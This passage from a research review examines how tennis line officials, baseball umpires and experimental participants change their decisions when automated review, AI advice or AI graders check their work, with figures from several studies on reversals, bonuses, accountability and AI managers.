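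Almog and colleagues think that officials were trying to avoid this second argument. Officials who simply wanted fewer reversals would have called more balls out, because on balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8 percent of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6 percent of mistaken "out" calls. If officials cared only about reversals, a reversed "out" call would need to be more than about one and a half times as unpleasant as a reversed "in" call to push them towards "in".

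Officials also adjusted during a match. They became more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye changed an "out" call to "in", and less likely after it changed an "in" call to "out". Each extra reversal of an "out" call moved their later calls 8.9 points further than a reversal of an "in" call did (p = 0.032). Some of this might be a reaction to the review rather than the correction, so a second comparison used challenges that upheld the original call as the baseline. Reversing an "out" call added 11.5 points to the later shift and reversing an "in" call added 6.7, but the difference is not statistically significant. Players choose which calls to challenge, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

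Learning could explain part of the shift towards calling balls "in". Officials called "in" on only 42.8 percent of balls within 20 mm of the line without challenges, and on 49.0 percent with them. Vision research suggests that people tend to misjudge the position of a fast-moving ball in a way that favours "out". Officials who saw on the screen that they had been calling too many good balls out might have corrected the habit even if nobody had jeered.

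Formal grading is a less likely cause. A leading official from the period told the researchers that umpires were not instructed to call more balls in, and that their training and assessment stayed the same. Hawk-Eye data was not used in their evaluations for the first couple of years. Umpires who performed well could still earn assignments to later rounds, and television commentators had already used Hawk-Eye replays to criticise calls before the challenge system began. The challenge system added immediate corrections, made in front of the players and the crowd, that affected the point.

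### Whether officials took less care

Overall, Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials concentrated less when they expected the cameras to catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the rate of mistaken first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a drop of about 8 percent from the earlier rate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The result varied with the kind of shot. On shots after the serve, which averaged 83 km/h, the mistake rate fell by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, a borderline significant result. On serves, which averaged 150 km/h, the overall mistake rate did not change, but for serves within 20 mm of the line it rose by 7.3 points from a base of about 32 percent. Extra attention may help an official follow a slower ball but help less at 150 km/h. Changing the threshold for a call takes no extra effort at either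 speed.

An earlier version of the study, from 2024, gave more weight to a general improvement. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, a study of baseball's challenge system, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) describe that version as finding fewer errors overall on close calls and a shift towards "in". The 2024 version used a structural model to attribute the shift to the psychological cost of being overruled. In the 2026 version, Almog and colleagues treat the gain in accuracy as uncertain and emphasise the trouble that follows each kind of reversal. The simple difference in error rates is 1.4 percentage points and statistically significant, but it shrinks and is no longer significant once they allow for the type of ball, point and match.

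Penalties can also change when people concentrate. Jim Archsmith and his colleagues found that baseball umpires pay more attention to important decisions, according to the University of Maryland. Paying close attention early in a game uses up their concentration and leads to mistakes later. Umpires also save attention for important calls they expect later. Archsmith attributes this partly to a dislike of the media attention that a bad call attracts at a tense moment.

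### What review is worth when officials adapt

A tournament considering a review system might estimate its value by multiplying the number of mistakes officials already make by the share that challenges correct. Almog and colleagues call this the engineering benchmark and show that it is inaccurate when officials change how they make calls. Their figures per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line are averages without statistical adjustment.

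| Per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" |
|---|---|---|
| First calls wrong, without challenges | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| First calls wrong, with challenges | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Corrected by a challenge | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Still wrong at the end | 4.10 | 4.92 |

The engineering benchmark applies the correction rates, 33.8 and 21.6 percent, to the mistakes officials made without challenges. Per 100 calls, it predicts 3.68 corrections and 10.2 remaining errors. Officials' actual calls under review had slightly fewer corrections but only about 9.0 remaining errors, because officials made fewer mistakes initially. Errors fell by 4.86 in total, so if all errors matter equally and corrections have no downside, review is worth about 32 percent more than the benchmark suggests.

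Compared with the benchmark, officials' adjustment left about 0.39 more uncorrected "in" errors per 100 calls and 1.57 fewer uncorrected "out" errors. Fewer errors remained overall, but if an "in" error does more than about four times as much harm as an "out" error, the adjustment makes review less valuable than the benchmark predicts.

The researchers illustrate this with the price of Hawk-Eye, which they take to be $50,000 a week for each court, or $80 for each close call. Suppose a wrong "out" call costs a tournament $400 and a wrong "in" call costs $4,000. Under the engineering benchmark, the system pays off if a wrong "out" call costs at least $386, so the tournament would buy it. Allowing for officials' adjustment raises that threshold to $435, so the tournament would not buy it.

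Correcting a call can itself do harm. If replaying a point did as much harm as the wrong call, correcting mistakes would bring no benefit, and review would have no value under the engineering benchmark. Review would still help by preventing about 1.4 mistakes per 100 calls. A hospital that used software to check diagnoses after treatment had started would face a similar problem, since correcting the record would not undo the treatment.

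### Two decades of grades in baseball

When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the home-plate umpire calls it a strike if it crossed the strike zone and a ball if it missed. The strike zone is the area over home plate roughly between the batter's knees and chest. Three strikes put the batter out and four balls send him to first base, so pitchers and catchers want strikes and batters want balls.

Major League Baseball began using cameras to check umpires' ball and strike calls in 2001. The system, QuesTec, eventually covered 13 ballparks. According to Mills (2017), in *Umpire Analytics*, the umpires' union had collapsed after a failed mass resignation in 1999, which left the league freer to monitor umpires. After each game, umpires received a disc with the location of every pitch and their own calls. One veteran, Jerry Crawford, said he threw his discs away, and the pitcher Curt Schilling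 smashed one of the cameras in 2003. In 2004 the league and a newer union agreed on terms for using the system, including an allowance for measurement error and a promise that hiring and firing decisions would not rest on the technology alone.

Umpires in some ballparks worked without the cameras, so researchers could compare monitored and unmonitored games. The economist John Charles Bradbury did so and, as Lee and colleagues summarise it, found some evidence that monitoring reduced shirking, but emphasised how readily umpires already followed the league's directives. The cameras may have added little because umpires knew before they were installed that their employer was watching.

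A system called Zone Evaluation replaced QuesTec around 2009 and gave baseball umpires a detailed online report after each game. Mills (2017), in *Technological innovations in monitoring and evaluation*, found that umpiring improved when the new monitoring began, and that younger umpires gained more from the better feedback and training. Accuracy measured against a fixed strike zone rose from 85.35 percent in 2008 to 89.0 percent in 2014.

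Between 2008 and 2015, the share of true strikes that umpires called correctly rose from 78.7 to 87.8 percent, and the share of true balls they called correctly rose from 88.4 to 90.7 percent. A change in threshold alone cannot improve both rates. Under signal detection theory, these figures imply that umpires' sensitivity rose from about 2.0 to 2.5, while their threshold moved slightly towards calling strikes. The figures include many easy pitches, and pitchers' habits may have changed, so the gain on difficult pitches could be smaller.

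Mills's evidence does not separate the effect of being graded from the effect of learning. An umpire can learn from a private grade that shows the location of each pitch he miscalled, and a younger umpire has more reason to study it if he is competing for a permanent job. Younger umpires probably also have better eyesight.

### A smaller margin in 2025

In December 2024 the league and the umpires' union reached a labour agreement that tightened the grading. Umpires could previously call a strike on a pitch up to two inches outside the zone without losing marks. The agreement replaced this with a margin of three-quarters of an inch on either side of the edge. Early press reports described the old margin as two-sided as well, but FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* (2025) corrects this.

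The correction matters because the old margin favoured strikes. Graders excused an umpire who called a strike on a pitch that had just missed the zone, but not one who called a ball on a pitch that had just caught it, so an umpire who couldn't tell was safer calling a strike. Suppose an umpire can place a pitch only to within two inches either way, and his best guess is that it crossed exactly at the edge of the zone. Under the old rule, graders would always accept a strike call but would accept a ball call only half the time. Under the new rule, they would accept either call about 69 percent of the time. To get the best grade, he should now switch from calling strikes to calling balls at the edge of the zone instead of one inch outside it. A reader made a similar argument in a comment on FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*.

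Baseball umpires became less likely to call strikes in 2025. FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 1* reports that their overall accuracy fell from 92.8 percent in 2023 to 92.5 percent in 2024, the first fall since tracking data began. In 2025 it rose to a record 92.83 percent because umpires made better calls on pitches outside the zone. Inside the zone, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, the largest drop on record. In the first month of the season, umpires called strikes on 42.7 percent of pitches within a ball's width of the edge, the lowest share ever, even though an unusually high 44.9 percent of those pitches had hit the zone.

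Umpires can raise their overall accuracy scores by calling more balls, because 68 percent of the pitches they judge are outside the zone. An umpire could therefore improve his score while getting worse at judging pitches inside the zone. Pitchers and catchers noticed that umpires were calling fewer strikes. The Los Angeles Angels' catcher, Travis d'Arnaud, correctly complained that every umpire's zone had shrunk. The league replied, also correctly, that accuracy was higher than ever at that point in a season, according to CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes* (2025).

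The league had changed only how it graded umpires. It had not told them to call a smaller zone, as Wilson points out in *MLB Players, Managers Frustrated Over Recent Change*. The new margin may not have caused the whole shift, since accuracy inside the zone had also fallen in the three seasons before 2025. The shift was also small, with CBS Sports putting the difference in the rate of ball and strike calls at less than one pitch per game.

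### What a grade affects

A bad grade has a limited effect on an experienced umpire's career. Ángel Hernández sued the league for racial discrimination after it passed him over for promotion to crew chief and for the World Series, and lost in 2021. The judge found that seniority and field evaluation ratings were two of many factors in promotions and "were not decisive on their own", the Daily Journal reported. The labour agreement gives the league "absolute and exclusive discretion" over promotions and assignments, according to Close Call Sports (2021), and the league's witness said that leadership mattered most in choosing crew chiefs.

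The best assignments do not closely follow accuracy. theScore's *MLB's best home plate umpires aren't working its biggest games* (2021) reported that half of the 28 umpires who had called postseason games that year were below average on balls and strikes. Mills reached a similar conclusion from earlier seasons. Grades matter more to minor league umpires trying to reach the major leagues, who need good marks from the tracking system to be promoted.

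A change of about an inch in the private scheme for marking umpires was followed by a visible change in how they called pitches across the league, although the marks were only loosely connected to pay and promotion. Mills suggests that professional pride may explain why umpires respond to scores that bring them little reward. If so, staff may also respond when a manager measures their disagreement with an AI system without punishing it.

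### Challenges in 2026

Since the start of the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge a call by tapping his helmet. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. A screen shows where the pitch crossed the plate, and the Automated Ball-Strike System gives the final ruling.

Lee and colleagues studied 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026, along with 8,447 challenges in games up to August 24. The ball-tracking system overturned 53.6 percent of the challenged calls. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reported 54 percent for the full season. For each edge of the strike zone, Lee and colleagues estimated the point at which an umpire was equally likely to call a ball or a strike, which corresponds to his threshold. They also estimated how sharply his calls switched around that point, which corresponds to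 his sensitivity.

They then extended the 2015–2025 trends to 2026 and compared the result with that year's calls. The boundary had moved inward more than the trend predicted, especially at the bottom and outside edges, but its sharpness was about as predicted. On pitches near the edge, umpires wrongly called strikes 33 to 51 percent less often than the 2015–2025 average, depending on the type of pitch. Wrong ball calls showed no consistent change, although they rose by 36 percent for changeups, a slower pitch meant to deceive the batter.

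Reversals had a short-lived effect. After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a wider zone at the same edge for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). After it changed a strike to a ball, they tended to call a narrower one, but not to a statistically significant degree. Neither effect was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, before any new reversal, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. Umpires also get feedback outside challenges, since they can ask the system's operator by earpiece whether they missed a pitch, according to OutKick's *How Have MLB Umpires Performed In The ABS Era So Far?*.

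The league changed the definition of the strike zone at the same time. The rulebook zone had depended on the batter's stance, but the automated zone is a flat rectangle 17 inches wide that extends from 27 to 53.5 percent of the batter's height. Lee and colleagues measured every season against this rectangle and adjusted for differences from the official zone of the time. They acknowledge that either change could still account for the shift, because every umpire faced both at once.

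The new grading margin is another possible cause. An abrupt change in the last of 11 seasons has little effect on a straight line fitted through them, so part of the 2026 departure from trend may have begun in 2025. Data from FanSided (2026), a network of fan sites and a weaker source, also suggest an earlier start. Called strikes well outside the zone fell from 0.077 percent of all pitches in 2022 to 0.032 percent in 2025, before players could challenge calls in major league regular-season games, and to 0.022 percent in early 2026.

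In 2025, minor league umpires, whose calls players could already challenge, called 93.1 percent of pitches correctly, compared with 92.8 percent for major league umpires, who did not yet face challenges. But major league umpires were more accurate both near the edge of the strike zone and away from it. The minor league figure was higher overall because minor league pitchers threw fewer difficult pitches near the edge. The overall figures alone therefore do not show how challenges affected accuracy.

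### Who can expose a mistake

Blum reported that catchers were far more successful than batters at challenging calls in 2026. Catchers and pitchers also challenged more often. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the fielding side challenged roughly 31 to 65 percent of the time and the batting side 19 to 30 percent, according to Lee and colleagues. A pitch wrongly called a ball is therefore more likely to be overturned than one wrongly called a strike, which gives umpires who want to avoid reversals a reason to call more strikes.

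Umpires as a group moved towards calling fewer strikes in 2026, so this incentive cannot explain the change across the league. It may explain smaller changes within a game, where pressure becomes uneven if, for example, one team has used up its challenges and the other has not. *Avoiding Being Caught* (2026), by Constantine Michopoulos and his colleagues, shows that uneven pressure can move umpires' thresholds within games, according to a summary by Almog and colleagues.

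Reviewing only some kinds of decision can therefore push people in a direction that the system's designers did not choose. If an insurer's software checked only the claims that staff approved, staff would have a reason to reject doubtful claims, even if the software was always right.

### Reversal in front of a crowd

On a Saturday in March 2026, Eugenio Suárez of the Cincinnati Reds challenged two third-strike calls in a row by the umpire C.B. Bucknor and won both. A television commentator said the challenges drew the loudest cheers of the game, even though the Reds had hit two home runs. Jacobs (2026) reported in *MLB's robot-assisted strike zone is exposing umpire errors in real time* that, by April 2, 78 percent of Bucknor's challenged calls had been reversed, against a league average of 55 percent.

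This kind of reversal penalises the umpire, whatever the league does with his grade. The challenge system may also relieve him of some blame. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) argues that a team that has wasted its challenges has only itself to blame for a bad call later in the game. It also notes that players were wrong in about half of their challenges in the highest minor league in 2025, which reflects well on the umpires.

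An umpire who dreads the crowd will try to avoid the calls most likely to embarrass him, while one who thinks responsibility now lies with the teams may worry less. Tennis officials' reactions to reversals fit the first prediction better, but neither sport's data can separate fear of embarrassment from a wish to be right. Lee and colleagues found that batters with several All-Star selections got a smaller strike zone than other batters before 2026, and that the gap narrowed once players could challenge calls.

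### Where the truth is disputed or arrives late

Hawk-Eye is so accurate that disagreeing with it is nearly the same as being wrong, and a public reversal penalises both. When a system makes more mistakes, workers who disagree with it are right more often. If an audience treated the AI's answer as final, Reviewer A from the earlier example would be publicly reversed eight times, six of them for catching the AI's errors. Almog and colleagues expect workers to respond differently to less reliable technology, because they can reasonably contest its judgment.

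On clay, a ball leaves a mark that an umpire can inspect, and players could ask for an inspection before Hawk-Eye existed. Clay tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye review in the years that Almog and colleagues studied. Lars Graf, a senior official, explained that "it might not agree with the mark the umpire is pointing at". These tournaments avoided conflicting evidence by relying on the mark alone. A hospital cannot avoid conflicts between symptoms and alerts in this way, because it cannot exclude a patient's symptoms.

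Baseball settled its dispute over which calls were correct by redefining the strike zone. Early versions of the automated zone followed the three-dimensional rulebook zone more closely, and players found the resulting calls unfamiliar, so the league adjusted the zone to match what umpires had been calling. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, by the umpire-rating site Ump Scorecards, treats the 2026 zone as a new definition of a strike. The site estimated that its new method, which also drops an allowance for measurement error, would count about 1.5 more pitches in every 100 as mistakes even if umpires' calls did not change. An agency judging whether a child was safe at home cannot settle the question by definition, as a league can with strikes.

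Umpires also learn almost immediately whether they were right. A baseball challenge takes about 15 seconds, and even with feedback that fast, Lee and colleagues found no sign of the challenge's effect by the umpire's next game. An Allegheny supervisor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, or never find out, so supervisors there are likely to be penalised for disagreeing long before anyone can tell whether they were wrong.

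## Controlled experiments with penalties, bonuses and AI evaluators

Baseball changed its grading rules, strike zone and challenge system within two seasons, which makes it hard to say what affected the umpires' behaviour. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time and randomly assign people to face a bonus, an observer or a different judge. In many tasks they also know every right answer, because they chose the cases.

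No published experiment appears to charge people a set amount each time they override an AI system. Researchers have instead paid people to decide for themselves, let an evaluator see how often they took the AI's advice, made them answer to someone for their work, or replaced a human grader with an AI one. These experiments give indirect evidence about the effect of such a charge.

Researchers in this field have rarely given much attention to how they pay participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Of the 88 that described payment, 41 mentioned only a base fee. A participant on a flat fee earns the same whether or not she catches the AI's errors, so those studies cannot show how people behave when errors reduce their pay.

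### Bonuses for deciding alone

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein and his colleagues say they knew of only one earlier study that varied the reward for a correct decision. They tested whether a bonus could offset the effort of deciding for oneself, which makes people defer to the AI too often. They gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each screen showed the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. Participants could accept the answer or solve the image themselves, in which case the AI's answer disappeared and they picked a category from a grid. People usually did better than the AI on ten of the images, worse on another ten and about equally well on the rest.

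The researchers put 60 people on each of three pay schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80. Standard pay was 6p for each right answer, however the participant reached it. The flat bonus scheme paid 3p for a right answer and another 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the image. The targeted scheme paid 3p for a right answer and another 6p for choosing to solve an image where the AI's confidence was low.

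| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct final answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed which button people pressed far more than they changed the answers they gave. Under the flat bonus, people accepted the AI's answer about a quarter as often, but their accuracy fell by only about a point.

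Participants could easily collect the flat bonus without thinking, by choosing to solve an image and then copying the AI's category from the grid. If the AI was right on 80 percent of a group of images, copying earned an average of 4.8p per image, compared with 2.4p for accepting its answers, and took only a few seconds longer. Copying paid twice as much as accepting however accurate the AI was. One participant, describing images where he or she was fairly sure and the AI agreed, wrote, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment."

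The flat bonus also didn't increase the reward for looking carefully. If the AI would get an image right 40 percent of the time and a careful person 60 percent, looking carefully earns on average 1.2p more than copying the AI's answer, under both standard pay and the flat bonus. The targeted bonus raises that gain to 1.8p when the AI's confidence is low, and pays nothing extra for copying the AI when its confidence is high.

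Not every matching answer was gaming, since people who honestly solve an image will often reach the same answer as the AI, and those who solve more images will match it more often. The flat-bonus group's speed is stronger evidence of gaming. They chose to solve 87 percent of their images, compared with about half under standard pay. Actually solving that many should have slowed them down, but they finished slightly more images in the five minutes.

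The targeted bonus was meant to improve accuracy on images that people usually judge better than the AI. Accuracy on those images was 57.3 percent under the targeted bonus, compared with 49.9 percent under standard pay and 48.2 percent under the flat bonus. But people on the targeted bonus reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer images.

These accuracy figures need more caution than the paper gives them. The overall differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group an ordinary test could not distinguish a gap that small from chance. Holstein and his colleagues report tiny p-values because they gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise, a method that seems to overstate the strength of evidence from 180 people. The fall in acceptance is well over one standard deviation and would be clear on any test.

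Participants in this experiment gave up a bonus if they accepted the AI's answer, and lost no money if they disagreed with it. Allegheny supervisors were in the reverse position, facing a burden when they departed from a score. Even so, the result suggests a risk in charging for any recorded action, because people can change what they record without changing their minds. A reviewer who was charged for each override could avoid the charge by clicking "accept", which is even less work than copying an answer from memory.

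### When an evaluator can see who took the advice

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, David Almog (2026) tested the effect of visible agreement on people who thought they were doing an ordinary job. Almog, who also worked on the tennis study, hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online labour market, and paid each $10 to sort 50 blurred photographs. Workers chose a category, saw the AI's answer and, if the two differed, could keep their own answer or switch. Almog told them that the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

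A human resources specialist then scored each worker, and the firm offered about 30 percent of them a second session at double the pay. The specialist saw the share of each worker's final answers that were right and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to pick the people likely to be most accurate in another session of the same task.

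Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when only their accuracy was visible, and in 26.2 percent when their switching was visible too. Accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. For every 100 images, workers whose switching was visible made about four fewer switches and gave nearly three fewer correct answers, so most of the extra advice they rejected was good. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate. They became less willing to take advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

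*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), the paper's previous version, explains the loss with a model. In it, κ is the probability that the AI is right, and λ is how much accuracy a worker would give up to avoid being seen to switch to the AI's answer. A worker who cares only about being right switches whenever her confidence in her own answer is at most κ. If she expects evaluators to mark her down for switching, she switches only when her confidence is at most κ − λ. With κ at 85 percent and λ at 10 points, a worker who is 80 percent sure keeps her own answer, although the AI is more likely to be right.

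If evaluators reward agreement instead, λ is negative and the cutoff rises above κ. The worker then takes the AI's advice even when she is the better judge, as a reviewer does when penalised for disagreeing. The model predicts that pressure either for or against agreeing lowers accuracy. Almog's experiment tested only pressure against agreeing, so it did not test the prediction about penalties for disagreeing.

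The workers had some reason to expect a penalty. Almog asked rehired workers to rate 20 returning colleagues on their accuracy and use of the AI, and based part of the raters' pay on how well a colleague they had rated highly later performed. Three extra switches lowered a colleague's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. A worker who expected such ratings would set λ at about a third and, in the model, would switch only when she was less than about 52 percent sure of her own answer.

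Almog told a third group that the specialist knew all the candidates had strong records, but these workers still held back from using the AI's advice. To try to find out what workers feared, he let them choose one sentence for their public feedback, praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when workers expected the feedback also to reveal whether they had used the AI more than average. This is weaker evidence than the switching result, because the instructions reminded these workers that heavy reliance on the AI might worry future employers.

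People held back from using AI even when no job was at stake. In Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, 220 people did the same kind of task for a bonus that depended only on accuracy and chance. They then joined a video call of a minute or two to hear whether they had won. Almog told half of them that he would also compare their use of the AI with the average during the call. That half used the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less than the other half and were 2.7 points less accurate. Both drops were about as large as in the Upwork experiment, although the two experiments had different groups of participants. Everyone had agreed to a video call beforehand, which probably kept away the people who would have minded it most.

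*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The researchers varied whether participants saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data alongside the AI's main advice. Participants followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice in 61.8 percent of cases when they saw only the main advice, and in 66.9 percent when they saw both additions. The gain came from following correct advice more often. The researchers detected no change in how often people corrected the AI's errors.

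A penalty for overriding the AI might raise accuracy on such a task in the same way, but it would do so by making people follow the AI more often in general, including when it was wrong. An organisation that keeps a reviewer to catch the AI's errors would not catch more of them.

### Having to answer for one's work

Managers can also make people answer for their work without rewarding or penalising them for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. Psychologists call this accountability, and some have studied whether it reduces automation bias.

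People follow wrong automated advice even when nobody presses them to. In a study for NASA, reported in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students do simulated flying tasks, such as tracking a target and watching gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The instructions said that the aid sometimes failed and the gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of them on average, while those without it missed 0.2. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it every time.

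No one had threatened to penalise these students for departing from the aid. They also underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent. They seem to have stopped watching the other instruments closely, or to have acted before looking at them. The aid was still useful overall. Students with it got about 89 of 100 events right, compared with 84 for those without it.

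Holding people accountable sometimes reduces errors of this kind. Wilkins's thesis notes that little accountability research covers people working with automation, but cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but the gap disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. Accountable students may have checked the worse aid more carefully. The result needs repeating because each of the four groups had only about 13 students.

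In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots, with fewer errors among those who felt accountable.

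Pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter's instruction adds little. Careful people may also be more likely to say they feel accountable, which could explain the link between feeling accountable and checking well. It is therefore uncertain whether an employer could produce the same care by announcing that reviewers will have to answer for their decisions.

The effect of accountability varies with the setting. Hall (2015), citing Lerner and Tetlock (1999), notes that it has weakened some cognitive biases and strengthened others. The effect probably depends on what people have to answer for, such as how a reviewer examined a case, whether her decision was right, or why she departed from the AI's answer. Accountable students in the combat task had a reason to check every target, because they might have to explain any mistake. The Allegheny form requires reasons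 only after an override, so a supervisor who accepts a bad score never has to explain how she checked it. Studies in which accountability improved checking are therefore poor support for override forms.

### Feeling responsible without a choice

A heavy enough penalty may lead a reviewer to conclude that she has no real choice, which could change how responsible she feels. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied how much choice people actually had. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six to choose from and others with four, two or one.

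In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced a failure. Those who had been able to select only one action felt less morally responsible for the crash than the rest, while those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with only one option also made better decisions in the earlier rounds, because the AI always left the right action available. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, and doing so could not save the drone.

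A reviewer who faces a heavy penalty for overriding the AI can still do so, unlike the drone overseers. But if she comes to believe that the penalty leaves her only one option, she may feel less responsible for the errors she lets through and less inclined to look for them. No experiment has tested this with a penalty instead of a disabled override button.

According to *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022), outside observers can overrate a user's contribution and blame her for a bad outcome even when she was right to trust the AI system. Managers may judge workers the same way. A user who works with a system far better than she is may correctly sense that she contributes little, and then interfere more than she should.

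### Writing for an AI judge

Employers have a strong financial reason to use AI to judge people's completed work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), ChatGPT graded several thousand image captions for $11.67 and a day of programming. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

An experiment in November 2024 tested whether people write differently for human and AI graders. The researchers paid 208 people to write captions for 20 everyday photographs, such as one of a vendor squeezing oranges. Participants knew that the grader would look for interesting, effortful and accurate captions, and that any caption ranked in the top 30 percent for its photograph would earn $1. About half expected a human grader and half expected ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Neither group knew about the other.

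People writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions than people writing for a human (251 characters against 229) and spent less time on them (85 seconds against 94). They pasted in text for 20.1 percent of captions, compared with 10.4 percent in the other group. Pasting was the researchers' main sign that someone had used an outside tool. Pasted captions took about a third as long as the others, and the time difference between the groups disappeared once the researchers controlled for pasting.

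It is harder to say whether the captions written for ChatGPT were worse. ChatGPT gave them lower grades than those written for a human, at 6.05 out of 9 against 6.32, but human graders gave them slightly higher grades, at 5.07 against 4.97. Human graders also gave longer captions higher grades, adding about a point for every extra 100 characters. Among captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave higher grades to those written for a human, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation.

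Holding length constant is questionable, because the judge people expected affected how much they wrote. Someone who writes more for ChatGPT and describes more of the photograph may produce a better caption overall, even if it reads a little worse than an equally long caption by someone else. The experiment gives good evidence that the expected judge changed how people worked, but weaker evidence that the work got worse.

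Participants also misjudged their graders. The researchers suspect that people writing for a human aimed for short, polished captions, but the human graders actually rewarded length. Workers adapt to what they think will be rewarded, so staff could also misjudge what an automated check on their decisions favours.

Anticipating ChatGPT may also have been less rewarding. When asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, people graded by a human averaged 4.41 out of 5 and people graded by ChatGPT averaged 4.09. Another possible explanation for the greater use of outside tools is that people expect a human to think less of them for using AI. In Almog's experiments, people used AI less when they expected a human to look at their use of it.

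Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, measured how much effort 1,491 online volunteers put into writing a message encouraging people to donate to a local food bank. Some volunteers learned that a group of people would judge their message, and others that an AI algorithm would. Some could also earn up to $1 for a good score, and another $10 if their message was among the 20 best.

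Among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, those expecting an AI judge spent 36 to 40 seconds (12 to 14 percent) less on the message. Those who cared more about the cause wrote for equally long with either judge. Performance pay made people write for longer, but paid volunteers as a whole still wrote for 23 seconds less when they had an AI judge.

The volunteers thought the AI was less fair and less transparent than human judges, but their main complaint was that it would be worse at recognising a good message. That belief explained much more of the drop in effort than their views on fairness or transparency did. Truthfully telling people that the AI would look for sympathetic and relatable messages changed their beliefs about its criteria but did not restore their effort. The quality of the messages hardly changed, partly because extra time was only weakly linked to better ratings.

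People have less reason to do good work if they believe that the judge cannot tell it from bad work. A reviewer might therefore check cases less carefully if software graded her overrides and she doubted that it could recognise a correct one, because she would not expect the extra care to improve her grade. In the experiment by Abel and colleagues, though, the AI judged only a message to donors and had no answer of its own for the volunteers to contradict.

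### Lower pay without complaint

These results might suggest that workers will resist an AI manager, and other experiments support that view. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) cites Schlund and Zitek (2024) among studies in which AI management reduced motivation, but reports no such reduction in its own experiment.

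In one experiment, 382 experienced players worked in a simulated workplace inside the video game Minecraft, where they tried to craft an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. A manager watched each round and rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively. Some workers had a human manager, usually a very good player. Others had a human advised by an AI system, an AI that applied rules written by people, or an AI trained on ratings of recorded games.

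Human managers paid workers an average of 29 cents a round, close to the 28 cents the workers would have earned based on their own ratings of their skill. The rule-based AI paid 18 cents, about 40 percent less than the human managers, mostly because it rated almost everyone as intermediate. The workers did not rate the AI as less fair than the human managers, and their motivation did not clearly fall.

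Dong and colleagues attribute this to workers reacting less strongly to disappointing ratings from the AI. Workers felt unfairly treated when a human manager rated them lower than they had rated themselves, but the rule-based AI's rating made less difference to how fair they thought the process was. Perceived fairness in one round predicted motivation in the next, so workers who did not feel wronged kept going. Workers also resented low ratings from a human who had seen the AI's advice.

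The AI trained on recorded games rated nearly half the workers as beginners and paid 11 cents, about 60 percent less than human managers. Workers thought it less fair, and their motivation fell. The two AI managers differed in both the size of the pay cut and how they judged people, so Dong and colleagues cannot say which caused the difference in workers' responses.

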